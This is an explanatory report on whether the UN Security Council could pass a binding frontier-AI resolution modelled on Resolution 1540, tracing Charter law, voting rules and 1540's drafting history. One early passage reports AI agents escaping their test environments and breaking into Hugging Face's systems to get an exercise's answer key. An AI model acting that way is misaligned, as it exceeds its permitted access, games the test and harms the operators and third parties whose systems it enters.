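# A Security Council resolution on frontier AI modelled on Resolution 1540

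## How the Security Council makes binding rules

The United Nations Security Council is the UN body mainly responsible for international peace and security. Its fifteen members can make binding decisions on security for all 193 UN member states, including those that had no vote. In 2004 the Council used that power in Resolution 1540, which obliges every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-State actors, meaning people or groups acting without a state's lawful authority.

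The Council could in principle use the same kind of order for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The idea became less remote on September 23, 2026, when the Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*. Adopting a binding rule would still take many more steps, most of them procedural.

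### What the rules would cover

The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) uses "frontier" to mean the most advanced models currently available, so a model that counts as frontier this year probably won't next year. A resolution that listed today's models by name would soon cover the wrong ones.

Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model. Engineers measure it in operations (single calculations on pairs of numbers) or, more roughly, in chips. Training produces the model weights, the long list of numbers that make up the finished model. The weights are stored as a computer file, and anyone who copies the file and has enough chips can run the model without the developer.

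Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' intentions and nobody can reliably stop or correct them. In a partial example from July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) escaped their isolated test environments at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days, according to Stanciuc. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, wrote in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) that the agents were trying to get the answer key to the exercise they had been set. Nobody at OpenAI intended this, but the episode ended within days, so it falls well short of a permanent loss of control.

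The main reason for wanting the Security Council to act on frontier AI is that the things a national law would regulate can leave the country. Model weights can be downloaded across borders. Traders can resell chips, and a developer who can't buy them can rent time on them in a data centre on another continent. A company that dislikes its country's rules can set up in a country that has none. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Council in September that the risks are global and individual countries cannot contain them, according to the summary in Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic told the same meeting that the world's governments, through the Council, have to set some kind of safeguards, as Borenstein and Peltz (2026) reported in *Heads of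 AI firms tell UN Security Council*.

The argument is stronger for weights, which move easily, than for the data centres that train frontier models, which take years to build and draw enormous amounts of power. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Council on November 24 that power over AI is concentrated in a handful of countries and companies, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Guterres meant this as a complaint, but if only a few states host frontier developers, an agreement among them would cover most of the problem today without the Council. A rule for all states would matter more for stolen or published weights, and for the developers who will emerge elsewhere once training at a given level gets cheaper.

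The US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the September meeting that worries about control were no reason to pause AI development or to constrain it with a new global governance structure, Borenstein and Peltz reported. The US position matters because, as a permanent member of the Council, the United States can veto a resolution.

### Who votes, and how

The Council has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten members elected for two-year terms. Any permanent member can veto a resolution, however many states support it, as CIVICUS Lens explains in *UN Security Council*. Russia has repeatedly blocked resolutions this way since it launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

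To pass, a resolution needs at least nine votes in favour and no vote against from a permanent member. A permanent member can abstain without vetoing the resolution, although Article 27 of the UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, requires the "concurring votes" of the permanent members, which could be read to mean that all five must vote yes. The Council has treated abstentions this way since its early years, and the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, accepted the practice in its 1971 advisory opinion on Namibia.

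On December 7, 2026, the Council adopted Resolution 2840, on the protection of medical care in war, with thirteen votes in favour while Russia and the United States abstained, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council adopts resolution on protection of medical care* (2026). Both are permanent members, but their abstentions did not block the resolution. They are still subject to whatever it requires, since abstaining does not exempt a state.

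In theory, a resolution could pass with all five permanent members abstaining if nine of the ten elected members voted for it. If any seven of the Council's fifteen members do not vote yes, the resolution fails even without a veto, because it needs nine yes votes.

Procedural questions, such as whether to hold a meeting, also need nine votes, but the permanent members cannot veto them. This makes it much easier to put AI on the Council's agenda than to pass a resolution on it.

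### The Charter articles that matter

UN member states give the Council primary responsibility for peace and security under Article 24 of the UN Charter, and agree that it acts on their behalf. Under Article 25, they agree to accept and carry out its decisions. Together, these articles allow the Council's fifteen members to bind all 193 UN member states.

Article 39 opens Chapter VII, the enforcement chapter of the UN Charter. It empowers the Council to determine that something threatens or has broken the peace, or that a state has committed aggression, and then to recommend or decide how to respond. In *Aware but Unwired*, New York University's Center on International Cooperation calls the article the trigger for Chapter VII action and considers its implications for AI underdeveloped.

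Article 41 covers measures short of armed force. It gives cutting off trade, transport, communications and diplomatic relations as examples, so the Council can choose others. States and lawyers dispute how far this choice extends, and in particular whether it includes writing general law.

Under Article 103, a state's obligations under the Charter prevail over its obligations under any other treaty. If the Council ordered states to control exports of advanced chips, a state would have to comply even if it had promised a neighbour unrestricted access to those chips in a trade agreement.

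A resolution's wording reflects these articles. The Council first determines that something is a threat to the peace, then states that it is acting under Chapter VII, and then "decides that all States shall" take specified measures. If the text omits any of these steps, reluctant governments can argue that it is only advice.

### From a meeting to a binding decision

Most of what the Council produces is much weaker than that. From weakest to strongest, the main options are:

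| Output | Who has to agree | Effect on states |
|---|---|---|
| A meeting | Nine members, if anyone forces a vote on holding it | None |
| A press statement, which the president gives to the media on the members' behalf | All fifteen members | None |
| A presidential statement, which the president reads out at a formal meeting and which enters the Council's record | All fifteen members | Political weight, no new duties |
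| A resolution that urges or calls on states to act | Nine members, with no veto | More political weight, no new duties |
| A Chapter VII resolution that "decides" | Nine members, with no veto | Binding on every member state |

The Council texts that are hardest to adopt are not always the most binding. A presidential statement creates no duties, yet any of the fifteen members can block it, including an elected member with no veto. In September 2026, members were due to adopt their first presidential statement on terrorism in five years, for the 25th anniversary of the September 11 attacks. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reported that the talks had been tense, partly over new language on technology. Members who want to go on record without the agreement of the whole Council can issue a joint statement in their own names. Four countries did so on AI in the Council. The Stimson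 Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* notes that their statement made no claims about governance.

The last two rows differ in their verbs, and one resolution can use both kinds. In Resolution 2840 the Council "demands" that warring parties respect medical facilities. It only "calls on" them to make sure that AI-enabled and autonomous systems do not undermine the protection of medical care, Xinhua reported. Lawyers generally read "demands" as an order and "calls on" as an appeal, but they consider more than the verb. In the Namibia opinion the court also looked at the discussions before a resolution and the Charter provisions behind it. The appeal in Resolution 2840 concerns the use of AI in war and places no duty on the companies that build frontier models or on the states that host them.

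The Council has gone about that far on AI. It has held formal meetings on the subject since July 2023, when the United Kingdom convened the first one, according to the *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) from Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work. The organisation's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) still described the Council's engagement with new technologies as limited, fragmented and politically contested.

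As of early December 2026, no state is publicly known to have tabled a draft Chapter VII resolution on frontier AI. One could still exist, because Council members share early drafts privately and a text can circulate for weeks before outsiders hear of it. But the public signs also suggest that there is none. When Guterres spoke to the Council in November, he asked for common baselines for frontier AI and a multilateral framework with independent oversight. He named the UN's scientific panel and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance as the means of achieving this, according to Xinhua, and both belong to the General Assembly's side of the UN. The Center on International Cooperation judges that the permanent members do not currently agree enough even to create a Council committee or a separate agenda item on AI, which would require far less agreement than a binding resolution.

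One AI governance text did reach a vote at the UN that month, in a committee of the General Assembly, where all 193 states have a vote and none has a veto. It passed by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, over objections from the United States and the European Union, as EconoTimes reported in *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The draft would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss civilian uses of AI. The 57 states opposed it even though Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations and would not have bound them.

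### Rules for one crisis and rules for all states

For most of its history the Council used Chapter VII against particular countries in particular crises. In August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait, it adopted Resolution 661, which ordered all states to stop trading with Iraq. The order bound every state but dealt with a single situation, and the Council could end it once that situation changed, as it did with most of the trade ban in 2003.

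In a legislative resolution, the Council sets a general duty for all states that is not tied to a specific situation. The duty covers a type of conduct wherever it occurs and has no time limit. The effect is close to that of a treaty, except that states are bound without signing.

The first clear example is Resolution 1373, which the Council adopted unanimously on September 28, 2001, seventeen days after the September 11 attacks. Acting under Chapter VII, the Council decided that all states must make it a crime to finance terrorism, freeze the assets of people who commit or attempt terrorist acts, and refuse such people safe haven. It also set up a committee to monitor compliance and gave states ninety days to send their first reports. The resolution applies to terrorism in general, names no country, and has no end date.

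The General Assembly adopted a treaty on terrorist financing in 1999, but by September 2001 only four states had ratified it, too few to bring it into force. With one vote, the Council made some of the treaty's main provisions binding on all 189 UN members at the time. This speed makes the method attractive to anyone who thinks an AI treaty would take too long.

The duties also lasted, and the counter-terrorism system that the Council built on Resolution 1373 was still running when ambassadors met to mark the anniversary in September 2026, according to Global Issues. In April 2004, the Council applied the same method to weapons of mass destruction in Resolution 1540.

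## What Resolution 1540 requires and how it was adopted

UN Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) is short, with a preamble, twelve numbered paragraphs and a footnote that defines three terms. The preamble affirms that the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and of the means to deliver them, is a threat to international peace and security. The Council had already said this in January 1992, in a presidential statement from a meeting of heads of state and government. In the Center for International Trade & Security's *The 1540 Compass* (2014), Richard Cupitt of the US State Department identifies that statement as the first of its kind. The Council had therefore held this position for twelve years when drafting began, and the arguments in 2004 were mostly about the duties the resolution would impose.

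### What states must do

Paragraph 1 bars every state from giving any support to non-State actors that try to develop, make, acquire, possess, transport, transfer or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery.

Paragraph 2 requires every state to adopt and enforce "appropriate effective laws" that prohibit non-State actors from doing any of those things. The laws must also cover attempts, accomplices and anyone who assists or finances these activities. The Council left each state to define the offences and set the penalties through its national procedures.

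Paragraph 3 is the longest, because it covers materials as well as people. States must have working controls over the weapons, the means of delivery and the materials that go into them, which means they must:

- keep account of these items and secure them wherever people produce, use, store or transport them;
- protect them physically;
- run border checks and policing that can catch smugglers, and brokers who arrange illegal deals for others;
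- control exports, including goods that only pass through the country, the financing and transport behind a sale, and the final user, with penalties for breaking the rules.

Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst (2004), in *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a legal briefing for the London institute Chatham House, point out that paragraph 3 requires a state to control the items whoever holds them, including industry and the state itself as well as terrorists.

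In paragraph 4 the Council set up what became the 1540 Committee, on which all fifteen Council members sit. The Council only "calls upon" states to send the committee a first report within six months, so reporting is voluntary. The US magazine Arms Control Today noted this when only about a third of UN members had sent a report.

In paragraph 5, the Council decides that none of these duties may conflict with or change what states have agreed under the three main weapons treaties: the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises five nuclear-weapon states and bars its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. The duties also may not change the work of the agencies that carry out inspections for the nuclear and chemical treaties.

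From paragraph 6 on, the Council mostly makes requests. It asks states to draw up lists of controlled goods, help countries that lack the money or expertise to comply, explain the new laws to industry and cooperate against smuggling. In paragraph 11 it says it will monitor the results closely and take further decisions if necessary. The resolution gives nobody the right to inspect a country and sets no penalty for failing to comply.

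### Three definitions in a footnote

The definitions apply "for the purpose of this resolution only". Drafters added that limit because they worried that other negotiators would reuse the wording elsewhere, according to the drafting history in Merav Datan's *Security Council Resolution 1540* (2005).

A **non-State actor** is a person or organisation that does something the resolution covers while "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". This includes terrorists, and the preamble mentions groups on the Council's terrorism lists. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst read the definition as wide enough to include ordinary companies too. A firm that ships chemical weapons without government permission would be a non-State actor, unlike a government weapons laboratory.

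**Means of delivery** are missiles, rockets and other unmanned systems that can deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and are "specially designed for such use". Earlier drafts had covered systems *intended* for such use. The narrower wording protects the ordinary trade in missiles and drones and spares prosecutors from having to prove a buyer's intent.

**Related materials** are materials, equipment and technology that could help someone design, develop, produce or use the weapons or their means of delivery, and that already appear in relevant treaties and arrangements or on national control lists. They include dual-use goods, which have both civilian and weapons uses. The Council relied on existing lists rather than writing its own. Some of these came from supplier groups with only thirty or forty members, such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group for nuclear goods and the Australia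 Group for chemical and biological ones.

The footnote does not define nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, evidently because the drafters thought that the treaties and common usage had already defined them.

### Seven months of drafting

Much of the resolution's wording predates its negotiation. In June 2002 the G8, a group of eight large economies that included every permanent member except China, met at Kananaskis in Canada and published six principles for keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. Cupitt found that the drafters of Resolution 1540 had reused wording from five of them. For example, the G8's call for "appropriate effective physical protection measures" reappears in paragraph 3. Diplomats like to reuse agreed language because they don't have to argue about it again. The drafters left out some of the stronger G8 ideas, including "catch-all" controls on goods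 that appear on no list but might still contribute to a weapon.

President George W. Bush asked for the resolution in a speech to the General Assembly on September 23, 2003. He wanted every UN member to make the spread of weapons of mass destruction a crime, adopt strict export controls and secure sensitive materials at home. Two days later the British foreign secretary, Jack Straw, complained to the Assembly that the Council had not addressed the issue for ten years. The French and Russian presidents, Jacques Chirac and Vladimir Putin, also called for action that month.

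While diplomats were drafting the resolution, a scandal broke over Abdul Qadeer Khan, the father of Pakistan's nuclear bomb programme, who had run a network that smuggled nuclear technology abroad. In October 2003 German and Italian authorities intercepted the *BBC China*, a ship bound for Libya, and found parts for uranium-enriching centrifuges in containers labelled as machine parts. Libya agreed to give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, and evidence about its suppliers came out. Pakistan brought in 26 people for questioning and put Khan under house arrest on January 31, 2004. He confessed publicly four days later. On February 11 Bush cited the case and urged the Council to pass the resolution quickly.

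The permanent members had meanwhile been negotiating among themselves. The United Kingdom reportedly shared an informal paper in October 2003 and Russia an informal draft resolution, while the United States was still working on its own text. Datan reports that new versions then appeared as often as every three or four days. Between December 16 and 19, the drafters added the words "Acting under Chapter VII" to two paragraphs, and by January the phrase applied to all the operative paragraphs. The December edits also extended the controls to "equipment and technology", which covered a huge range of civilian goods.

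Arms Control Today's *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Resolution on Denying Terrorists WMD* reports that the United States took nearly three months to write its proposal, another three to persuade the other permanent members, and one more to win over the rest of the Council. The ten elected members, who had two-thirds of the votes, therefore got about one month of the seven. They could learn about the text before then, however. Datan describes the closed talks as intentionally porous, so that other governments, journalists and campaigners could follow the early drafts and comment on them.

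### What China and Russia obtained

China, the last permanent member to agree, objected to the word "interdict". The December drafts called on states to cooperate to prevent, "and if necessary interdict", shipments that would help to spread these weapons. Interdicting a ship means stopping it and seizing or turning back its cargo. In May 2003 the Bush administration had launched the Proliferation Security Initiative, in which a group of countries agreed to interdict suspicious shipments, and China doubted that the initiative was legal. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Nonproliferation Resolution Advances at UN* (2004) reported that Washington had worked hardest to persuade Beijing, though a US official also remarked that everybody had objected to something at one time or another.

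The January and February drafts contained the word, but the text the United States formally introduced on March 24 did not. It called instead for "cooperative action to prevent illicit trafficking". A reporter asked the US ambassador, John Negroponte, whether the change had been made to win China's acceptance. Negroponte responded by asking if there were any other questions, according to the transcript in the Acronym Institute's *US introduces Draft Resolution on Non-Proliferation into the UN Security Council* (2004). China's ambassador told the Council in April that the reference had been removed at his delegation's request.

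It is less clear how much China gained by keeping an authorisation out of the text. Negroponte stressed that nothing in the resolution stopped the interception programme, which the participating countries ran under existing law. In Arms Control Today's *Interview with Assistant Secretary of State Stephen Rademaker*, Rademaker went further and said Resolution 1540 had "endorsed" the programme.

Russia's aims are harder to separate from the text, because Russia helped to start the process and co-sponsored the resolution. According to the Acronym Institute's text of his September 2003 speech to the General Assembly, Putin said the most dangerous challenge was such weapons getting into the hands of terrorists, and recommended wider membership of existing treaties and stronger verification. In April 2004 Russia's representative likewise wanted a resolution that targeted terrorists and the black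 market and did not interfere with the treaties or peaceful technical cooperation. Paragraph 5 and the focus on non-State actors gave Russia most of what it wanted.

### The open debate of April 22

The Council normally discusses drafts in closed sessions. For Resolution 1540, six countries without a seat (Canada, Mexico, New Zealand, South Africa, Sweden and Switzerland) asked for a public meeting, and campaign groups such as the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom lobbied foreign ministries for one. The UN Security Council's *4950th meeting* (2004) records that more than a quarter of all UN members asked to speak. The Council president, Germany's ambassador Gunter Pleuger, limited each speaker to four minutes.

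Nearly everyone accepted that terrorists might get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and that the treaties, which bind states, left a gap, so the objections were about the method. India's ambassador worried that the Council was taking on ever wider powers to legislate for the world while also supervising the results, and asked, "But who will monitor the monitors?" India also refused to accept any duty that came from a treaty it had not signed. It did not want the Council to set norms on export controls because, in its experience, such controls kept technology from responsible countries. Algeria thought the Charter gave the Council no general mandate to legislate but was ready to accept an exception because the matter was urgent. Singapore agreed that a treaty would be ideal but said there was no time for one.

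Other speakers feared that the phrase "Acting under Chapter VII" would allow states to use force. The United States and the United Kingdom had invaded Iraq a year earlier, relying partly on old Council resolutions that most other members read differently. In March, a spokesman at the US mission had told Arms Control Today that governments that did not comply might face threats of sanctions or military force. In the debate, both sponsors said the opposite. The British representative, Adam Thomson, said that the draft was not about coercion and that any enforcement would need a new Council decision.

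Brazil argued that the reference to Chapter VII was unnecessary, since Article 25 of the Charter already makes Council decisions binding. Failing that, Brazil wanted the reference to cover only the first three paragraphs. Algeria, Benin and Chile made similar suggestions. These proposals were close to what the permanent members had themselves circulated in mid-December. The sponsors refused. France explained that the reference established the legal basis, a threat to the peace, and showed how serious the Council was. Spain added that it would be hard to explain leaving Chapter VII out after using it for Resolution 1373, the counter-terrorism resolution of 2001.

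States also disagreed about disarmament. South Africa, Germany, Norway and others held that the surest way to keep terrorists from getting such weapons was for states to destroy their own. The sponsors added two references to disarmament in the preamble, one before the debate and one after it, but none in the operative paragraphs. Thomson said that bringing in too many other issues would risk deadlock.

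South Africa and Peru also complained about vagueness. Unlike South African law, the draft had no exact lists of controlled goods, although many of the materials concerned are found in hospitals, universities, veterinary clinics and farm research centres. The sponsors left the definitions as they were. Cupitt suspects they did not want to reopen wording that had been hard to agree on.

### What changed before the vote

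The sponsors changed the resolution substantially in the five weeks between the March 24 draft, which the Acronym Institute published, and the adopted text.

| Point | Draft of March 24 | Text of April 28 |
|---|---|---|
| State support for non-State actors | The Council "calls upon" states to refrain | The Council "decides" that states shall refrain |
| National laws | States shall adopt them | States shall adopt them "in accordance with their national procedures" |
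| Existing treaties | All states should adopt and implement them | States that have joined them should implement them |
| Past conduct | Not mentioned | The preamble looks to responses "henceforth" |
| Committee | Up to six months | Up to two years |
| First reports | Within 90 days | Within six months |
| Disarmament | Not mentioned | Two references in the preamble |

Most of these changes addressed someone's concerns, but the first made the resolution stricter, so consultation did not only weaken the text. The committee also got a longer term, because Germany, Chile, Canada and others thought six months was too short for states to pass laws and report on them. Datan reports that the United States at first resisted having any such committee and agreed to its final form only two weeks before the vote.

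### Why Pakistan voted yes

Pakistan was the most sceptical elected member of the Council in 2004. It had nuclear weapons outside the NPT, and its most famous nuclear scientist had just confessed to running a smuggling ring. On April 22 its ambassador, Munir Akram, raised six objections. He argued that the Council had no clear right to prescribe laws, that a resolution about non-State actors put the obligations on states, and that Chapter VII did not apply because the threat was real but not imminent. He also objected that the promise of "further decisions" allowed for later coercion, that the committee could harass countries about why they had not joined the NPT, and that the definitions borrowed lists from groups with restricted membership.

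Six days later Akram voted in favour and explained why in the record of the adoption, the UN Security Council's *4956th meeting* (2004). The sponsors had revised the draft three times. They had assured the Council that states would write their own laws, and paragraph 2 now reflected this. At Pakistan's request they had grouped the paragraphs beginning with "decides" at the front, to make clear where the binding part ended. They had limited three passages to states that had already joined the relevant treaties. They had also inserted "henceforth", which Pakistan took to mean that the resolution did not apply to anything before April 28, 2004.

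That last word protected Pakistan over the Khan affair. Arms Control Today saw in it a clear wish to shield the country from outside pressure over the smuggling ring. Akram also said on the record that Pakistan would accept no demand for access to its nuclear sites, "much less inspections", though nothing in the text required inspections.

Akram also welcomed the committee's two-year limit and hoped that treaties would soon relieve the Council of its exceptional role. But the Council has since extended the committee's mandate until November 2032, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

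The sponsors could have passed the resolution without Pakistan. France, the Philippines, Romania, Russia, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States sponsored the final draft, and China, Germany and Chile had spoken in favour of a resolution. That made ten votes, one more than needed, and there was no sign of a veto. But the resolution depended on every government acting, including those not on the Council, and a split vote would have given reluctant ones an excuse not to. US officials also wanted to vote before the Council presidency passed from Germany to Pakistan in May. All fifteen members voted in favour on April 28.

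### What made agreement possible

The Council could forbid these weapons without describing them because the Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon, the Biological Weapons Convention describes the agents and equipment it bans, and the supplier groups had lists of parts and ingredients. Most of the difficulty over definitions concerned civilian goods and delivery systems. No treaty defines frontier AI, so a drafter would also face disputes over how to define the resolution's main subject.

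Also, no government wanted to defend terrorists or nuclear smugglers, and none claimed that its private citizens should be free to own nerve gas. The burden on governments was paperwork, policing and some injury to their pride. The Philippine ambassador, who spoke first on April 22, observed that a country with no such weapons and nothing to spread would have the same obligations as the countries that made them.

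The permanent members gave up very little. Paragraph 3 did impose duties on them, and the British ambassador insisted after the vote that these bound permanent members like everyone else. But a government's own arsenal operates under that government's lawful authority, so paragraphs 1 and 2 do not cover it, and paragraph 3 only obliges the government to guard it. Akram said bluntly that the underlying problem was that the Council cannot enforce the disarmament promises of five members who can veto its decisions. Frontier AI differs most here because its leading developers are lawful companies, many of them in the United States and China, and it isn't obvious that a company which merely obeys the law is "acting under the lawful authority" of a state in the sense of the 2004 footnote. This question hardly arises with nerve gas, since private production is almost always a crime.

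The Khan affair's influence on Resolution 1540 is easy to overrate. The resolution's main ideas were on paper by June 2002, more than a year before the public learned of Khan's network. Cupitt concludes that the revelations, and the Madrid train bombings of March 2004, probably helped to gather support for the resolution. Datan doubts that its definition of a non-State actor would clearly have covered Khan, because his network was so bound up with the Pakistani state that outsiders could not tell whose authority it was acting under. The affair did give ambassadors an example to point to, with a ship, a cargo and a confession, when they argued that treaties between states had left a gap.

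Cupitt gives more weight to the leaders who asked for action at the same session of the General Assembly, and to the language that four of the five permanent members had already agreed at Kananaskis. These gave negotiators room to be bold and left them only a narrow set of disputes to settle. The United States wanted the resolution enough to make concessions on the rest. It dropped interdiction to satisfy China, accepted a committee it had resisted and rewrote its treaty language to satisfy Pakistan.

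## Whether the Charter allows such a resolution on AI

All fifteen Council members voted for Resolution 1540, but several states that spoke in the 2004 debate doubted that the UN Charter gave the Council power to make such rules. A resolution on frontier AI would revive that dispute over a subject much further from the Council's usual work. The argument that it would be lawful has four steps:

1. The Council may decide for itself what threatens the peace.
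2. A threat may be general, with no particular country or crisis behind it.
3. The Council's response may include general rules for all states.
4. Frontier AI, or something that people or AI systems do with it, is such a threat.

Resolutions 1373 and 1540 are very useful for judging whether the Council may legislate, but much less useful for judging whether AI threatens the peace.

### Who decides what threatens the peace

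Under Article 39 the Council "shall determine the existence of any threat to the peace", and the Charter does not define a threat. The fullest judicial discussion of this power is the *Decision on the Defence Motion for Interlocutory Appeal on Jurisdiction* (1995), known as *Tadić*, from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY). The Council created this war crimes court in The Hague under Chapter VII in 1993. Duško Tadić, the first person to stand trial there, argued that the Council had no power to set up a court, and the appeals judges rejected his argument.

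The judges described a threat to the peace as "more of a political concept" than an act of aggression is, and held that the Council has very wide discretion in identifying such a threat. They also held that this discretion has limits, because the Council was created by a treaty, the UN Charter, and Article 24 requires it to act in accordance with the UN's purposes and principles.

Critics object that the Council's power to identify threats would let it act on anything it chose to call a threat. *Tadić* only partly answers this objection, because the judges did not specify the limits of this power. The case concerned an actual war, which Tadić himself had by then conceded the Council could treat as a threat.

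It is also unclear who would enforce the limits. In its Namibia opinion of 1971, the International Court of Justice said that it had no power to review the decisions of other UN organs, but it considered the objections to the resolutions anyway because it had to do so to reach an answer. The ICTY judges in *Tadić* followed that example and examined the Council's act as far as their own case required. One of them, Judge Li, thought even this went too far, and wrote in a separate opinion that the existence of a threat is a political question on which judges are "really ignorant".

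A challenge to an AI resolution would probably arise in the same indirect way. A developer fined under a national law implementing the resolution might argue in court that the Council had exceeded its powers. Under the reasoning in *Tadić*, judges would have the strongest grounds to intervene if the resolution plainly contradicted the Charter's purposes. A rule meant to prevent mass casualties seems unlikely to do that.

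### Threats with no single country behind them

In the 1990s the Council used Chapter VII for many new tasks, such as running territories, settling borders and trying war criminals. The Austrian diplomat Marschik (2005) points out in *The Security Council as World Legislator* that each of these still concerned a particular conflict in a particular place. Resolution 1373 was not limited in this way, and Paul Szasz, a former UN lawyer, wrote in 2002 that it was the first time the Council had given orders to all states without aiming to discipline one of them. Costa Rica's delegate made a similar point in the General Assembly, and Talmon (2005) quotes the remark at the start of *The Security Council as World Legislature*.

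The legal scholar Matthew Happold argued in 2003 that the Council had gone beyond its powers, because Chapter VII lets it respond to specific situations, while states make general rules by treaty. Musmeci (2023) examines the same argument.

Michael Wood, who was the British Foreign Office's chief legal adviser when the Council adopted Resolution 1540, had once written something that sounds like support for Happold. In 1998 he said that the Council "does not lay down new rules of general application". But Wood and Sthoeger (2022), in *The Legal Nature of the Security Council*, explain that the sentence described what the Council did in the 1990s and not what the law allowed. They give three reasons for thinking that a threat can be general:

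- Nothing in Article 39 limits threats to specific ones. A breach of the peace or an act of aggression usually has a place and a date, but a threat need not.
- The Charter exists to keep the peace. If some dangers are global and urgent, and treaties take too long, a narrow reading would defeat that purpose.
- States have gone along with it. The Council adopted its legislative resolutions unanimously and has reaffirmed them many times, and nearly all states try to comply.

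Wood and Sthoeger add that the complaints about Resolution 1540 were mostly about whether the Council should act in this way, not whether it could. That seems to understate the legal objections a little. Wang (2025), in *"Legislative Power" of the United Nations Security Council*, lists nine states that objected at the time: Algeria, Egypt, India, Iran, Mexico, Nepal, Pakistan, South Korea and Switzerland. Algeria, for example, questioned the Council's mandate in the debate but still voted for the resolution.

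How much that vote proves depends on how far practice can change the meaning of a treaty. In *Tadić* the judges accepted that civil wars can threaten international peace, partly because the Council had long treated them that way with the encouragement of other UN members. The Council has built a similar record on general threats since 2001. A sceptic could reply that small states comply with the Council because refusing would harm them, not because they agree. But no court has accepted that argument, and a drafter in 2026 can reasonably treat the point as settled in practice.

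### General rules as a response

Tadić's lawyers also argued that Article 41 allows economic and diplomatic measures, such as cutting off trade, but does not mention courts. The judges answered that the measures it lists are examples, and that it requires only that a measure not involve armed force. They added that a measure does not become unlawful because it fails to restore peace. A resolution on AI could therefore be lawful without being certain to work.

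Opponents of Council legislation can quote *Tadić* too. The judges observed that the UN has no legislature and that no body has formal power to enact laws for all states, though they added that the Council has a limited power to take binding decisions under Chapter VII. They also upheld only a court for one war, which is quite different from a permanent rule for all states.

Wood and Sthoeger argue that the word "legislature" confuses the matter. When the Council orders an arms embargo on one country, it already tells every state what its companies may not sell. They argue that a general rule differs from an embargo in scope, so it is lawful if the threat is general.

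The Council has since imposed more detailed technical requirements. Resolution 2396 of December 2017, on foreign terrorist fighters, required all states to set up systems for collecting passenger data from airlines and to collect biometric data, such as fingerprints, to identify terrorists. Governments can collect the passenger data only by placing duties on private companies, so Resolution 2396 is a closer precedent than Resolution 1540 for requiring developers to report large training runs.

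Some measures on compute would come close to the examples in Article 41. The article mentions interrupting "other means of communication", and Security Council Report notes that lawyers have cited this phrase to support measures against digital networks. An order to cut off a sanctioned group's remote access to a data centre would fit the phrase fairly well, while a duty to test models before release would fit it less well and would rest on the Council's general power to choose measures.

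Wang takes a middle position. He denies that the Council has legislative power and calls its legislative resolutions *détournement de pouvoir*, the French administrative law term for using a power for a purpose other than the one it was given for. Yet he holds that the resolutions are binding and within the Council's powers, so on his view, as on Wood and Sthoeger's, governments must obey them. They differ more on the future. Wang thinks that changes in world politics have made any expansion of the power impossible, and that the Council learned from the reaction to Resolution 1540 and has largely avoided legislating for a decade.

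### The limits that lawyers propose

Even the defenders of Council legislation want to restrict it. Talmon accepts that the Council can make general rules to keep the peace but holds that they should be proportionate, going no further than the threat requires. Wood and Sthoeger expect general measures to be necessary only rarely. They also refer to safeguards that Eric Rosand, then a US government lawyer, proposed in 2004. Rosand had defended Resolutions 1373 and 1540 as answers to urgent global threats that existing law did not cover. New York University's Institute for International Law and Justice (IILJ, 2017) wants transparency, participation and accountability in the process, and advises the Council to keep its extraordinary powers for extraordinary purposes.

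Part of the case for necessity would be easy to make, because no treaty imposes safety duties for frontier AI on all states. But opponents could say that governments have hardly tried to negotiate such a treaty, and that nobody can yet call treaty negotiation too slow. The sponsors of Resolution 1540, by contrast, could point to three existing weapons treaties that were aimed at states and did not deal directly with terrorists.

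Whether the resolution is proportionate depends on its text. A duty on every government to license AI developers would be excessive for countries with no developers and no large data centres. Duties that apply only where somebody trains very large models or stores their weights would be easier to defend.

Broad support is the hardest of these tests, since a General Assembly committee split over even a non-binding AI text in November 2026.

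Courts add a further limit based on human rights. Article 103 puts Council decisions above other treaties, but European judges have found ways to avoid applying it. After the Council ordered states to freeze the assets of people on its terrorism lists, the Court of Justice of the European Union reviewed the EU regulations implementing the order under EU law alone. In *Kadi* (2008), it annulled one of them as it applied to a Saudi businessman. The European Court of Human Rights took a gentler approach in *Al-Jedda*, which concerned a man detained by British forces in Iraq. It presumes that the Council does not intend states to breach human rights unless the resolution contains clear and explicit language to that effect.

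This matters for AI because publishing model weights is arguably a form of expression. If the Council "decides" that states shall prevent the spread of dangerous models, a European court might interpret the resolution as not covering open publication. A drafter who wants to prohibit the publication of certain weights would have to say so explicitly in the text and defend it in the negotiations.

### Precedents for unconventional threats

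Security Council Report describes the Charter as technology-neutral because its main provisions on peace concern effects, not the means that cause them. The organisation also regards findings of a threat to the peace under Article 39 as fundamentally political, which gives the Council wide discretion. The Council's use of that discretion on subjects other than war is less encouraging for a resolution on AI.

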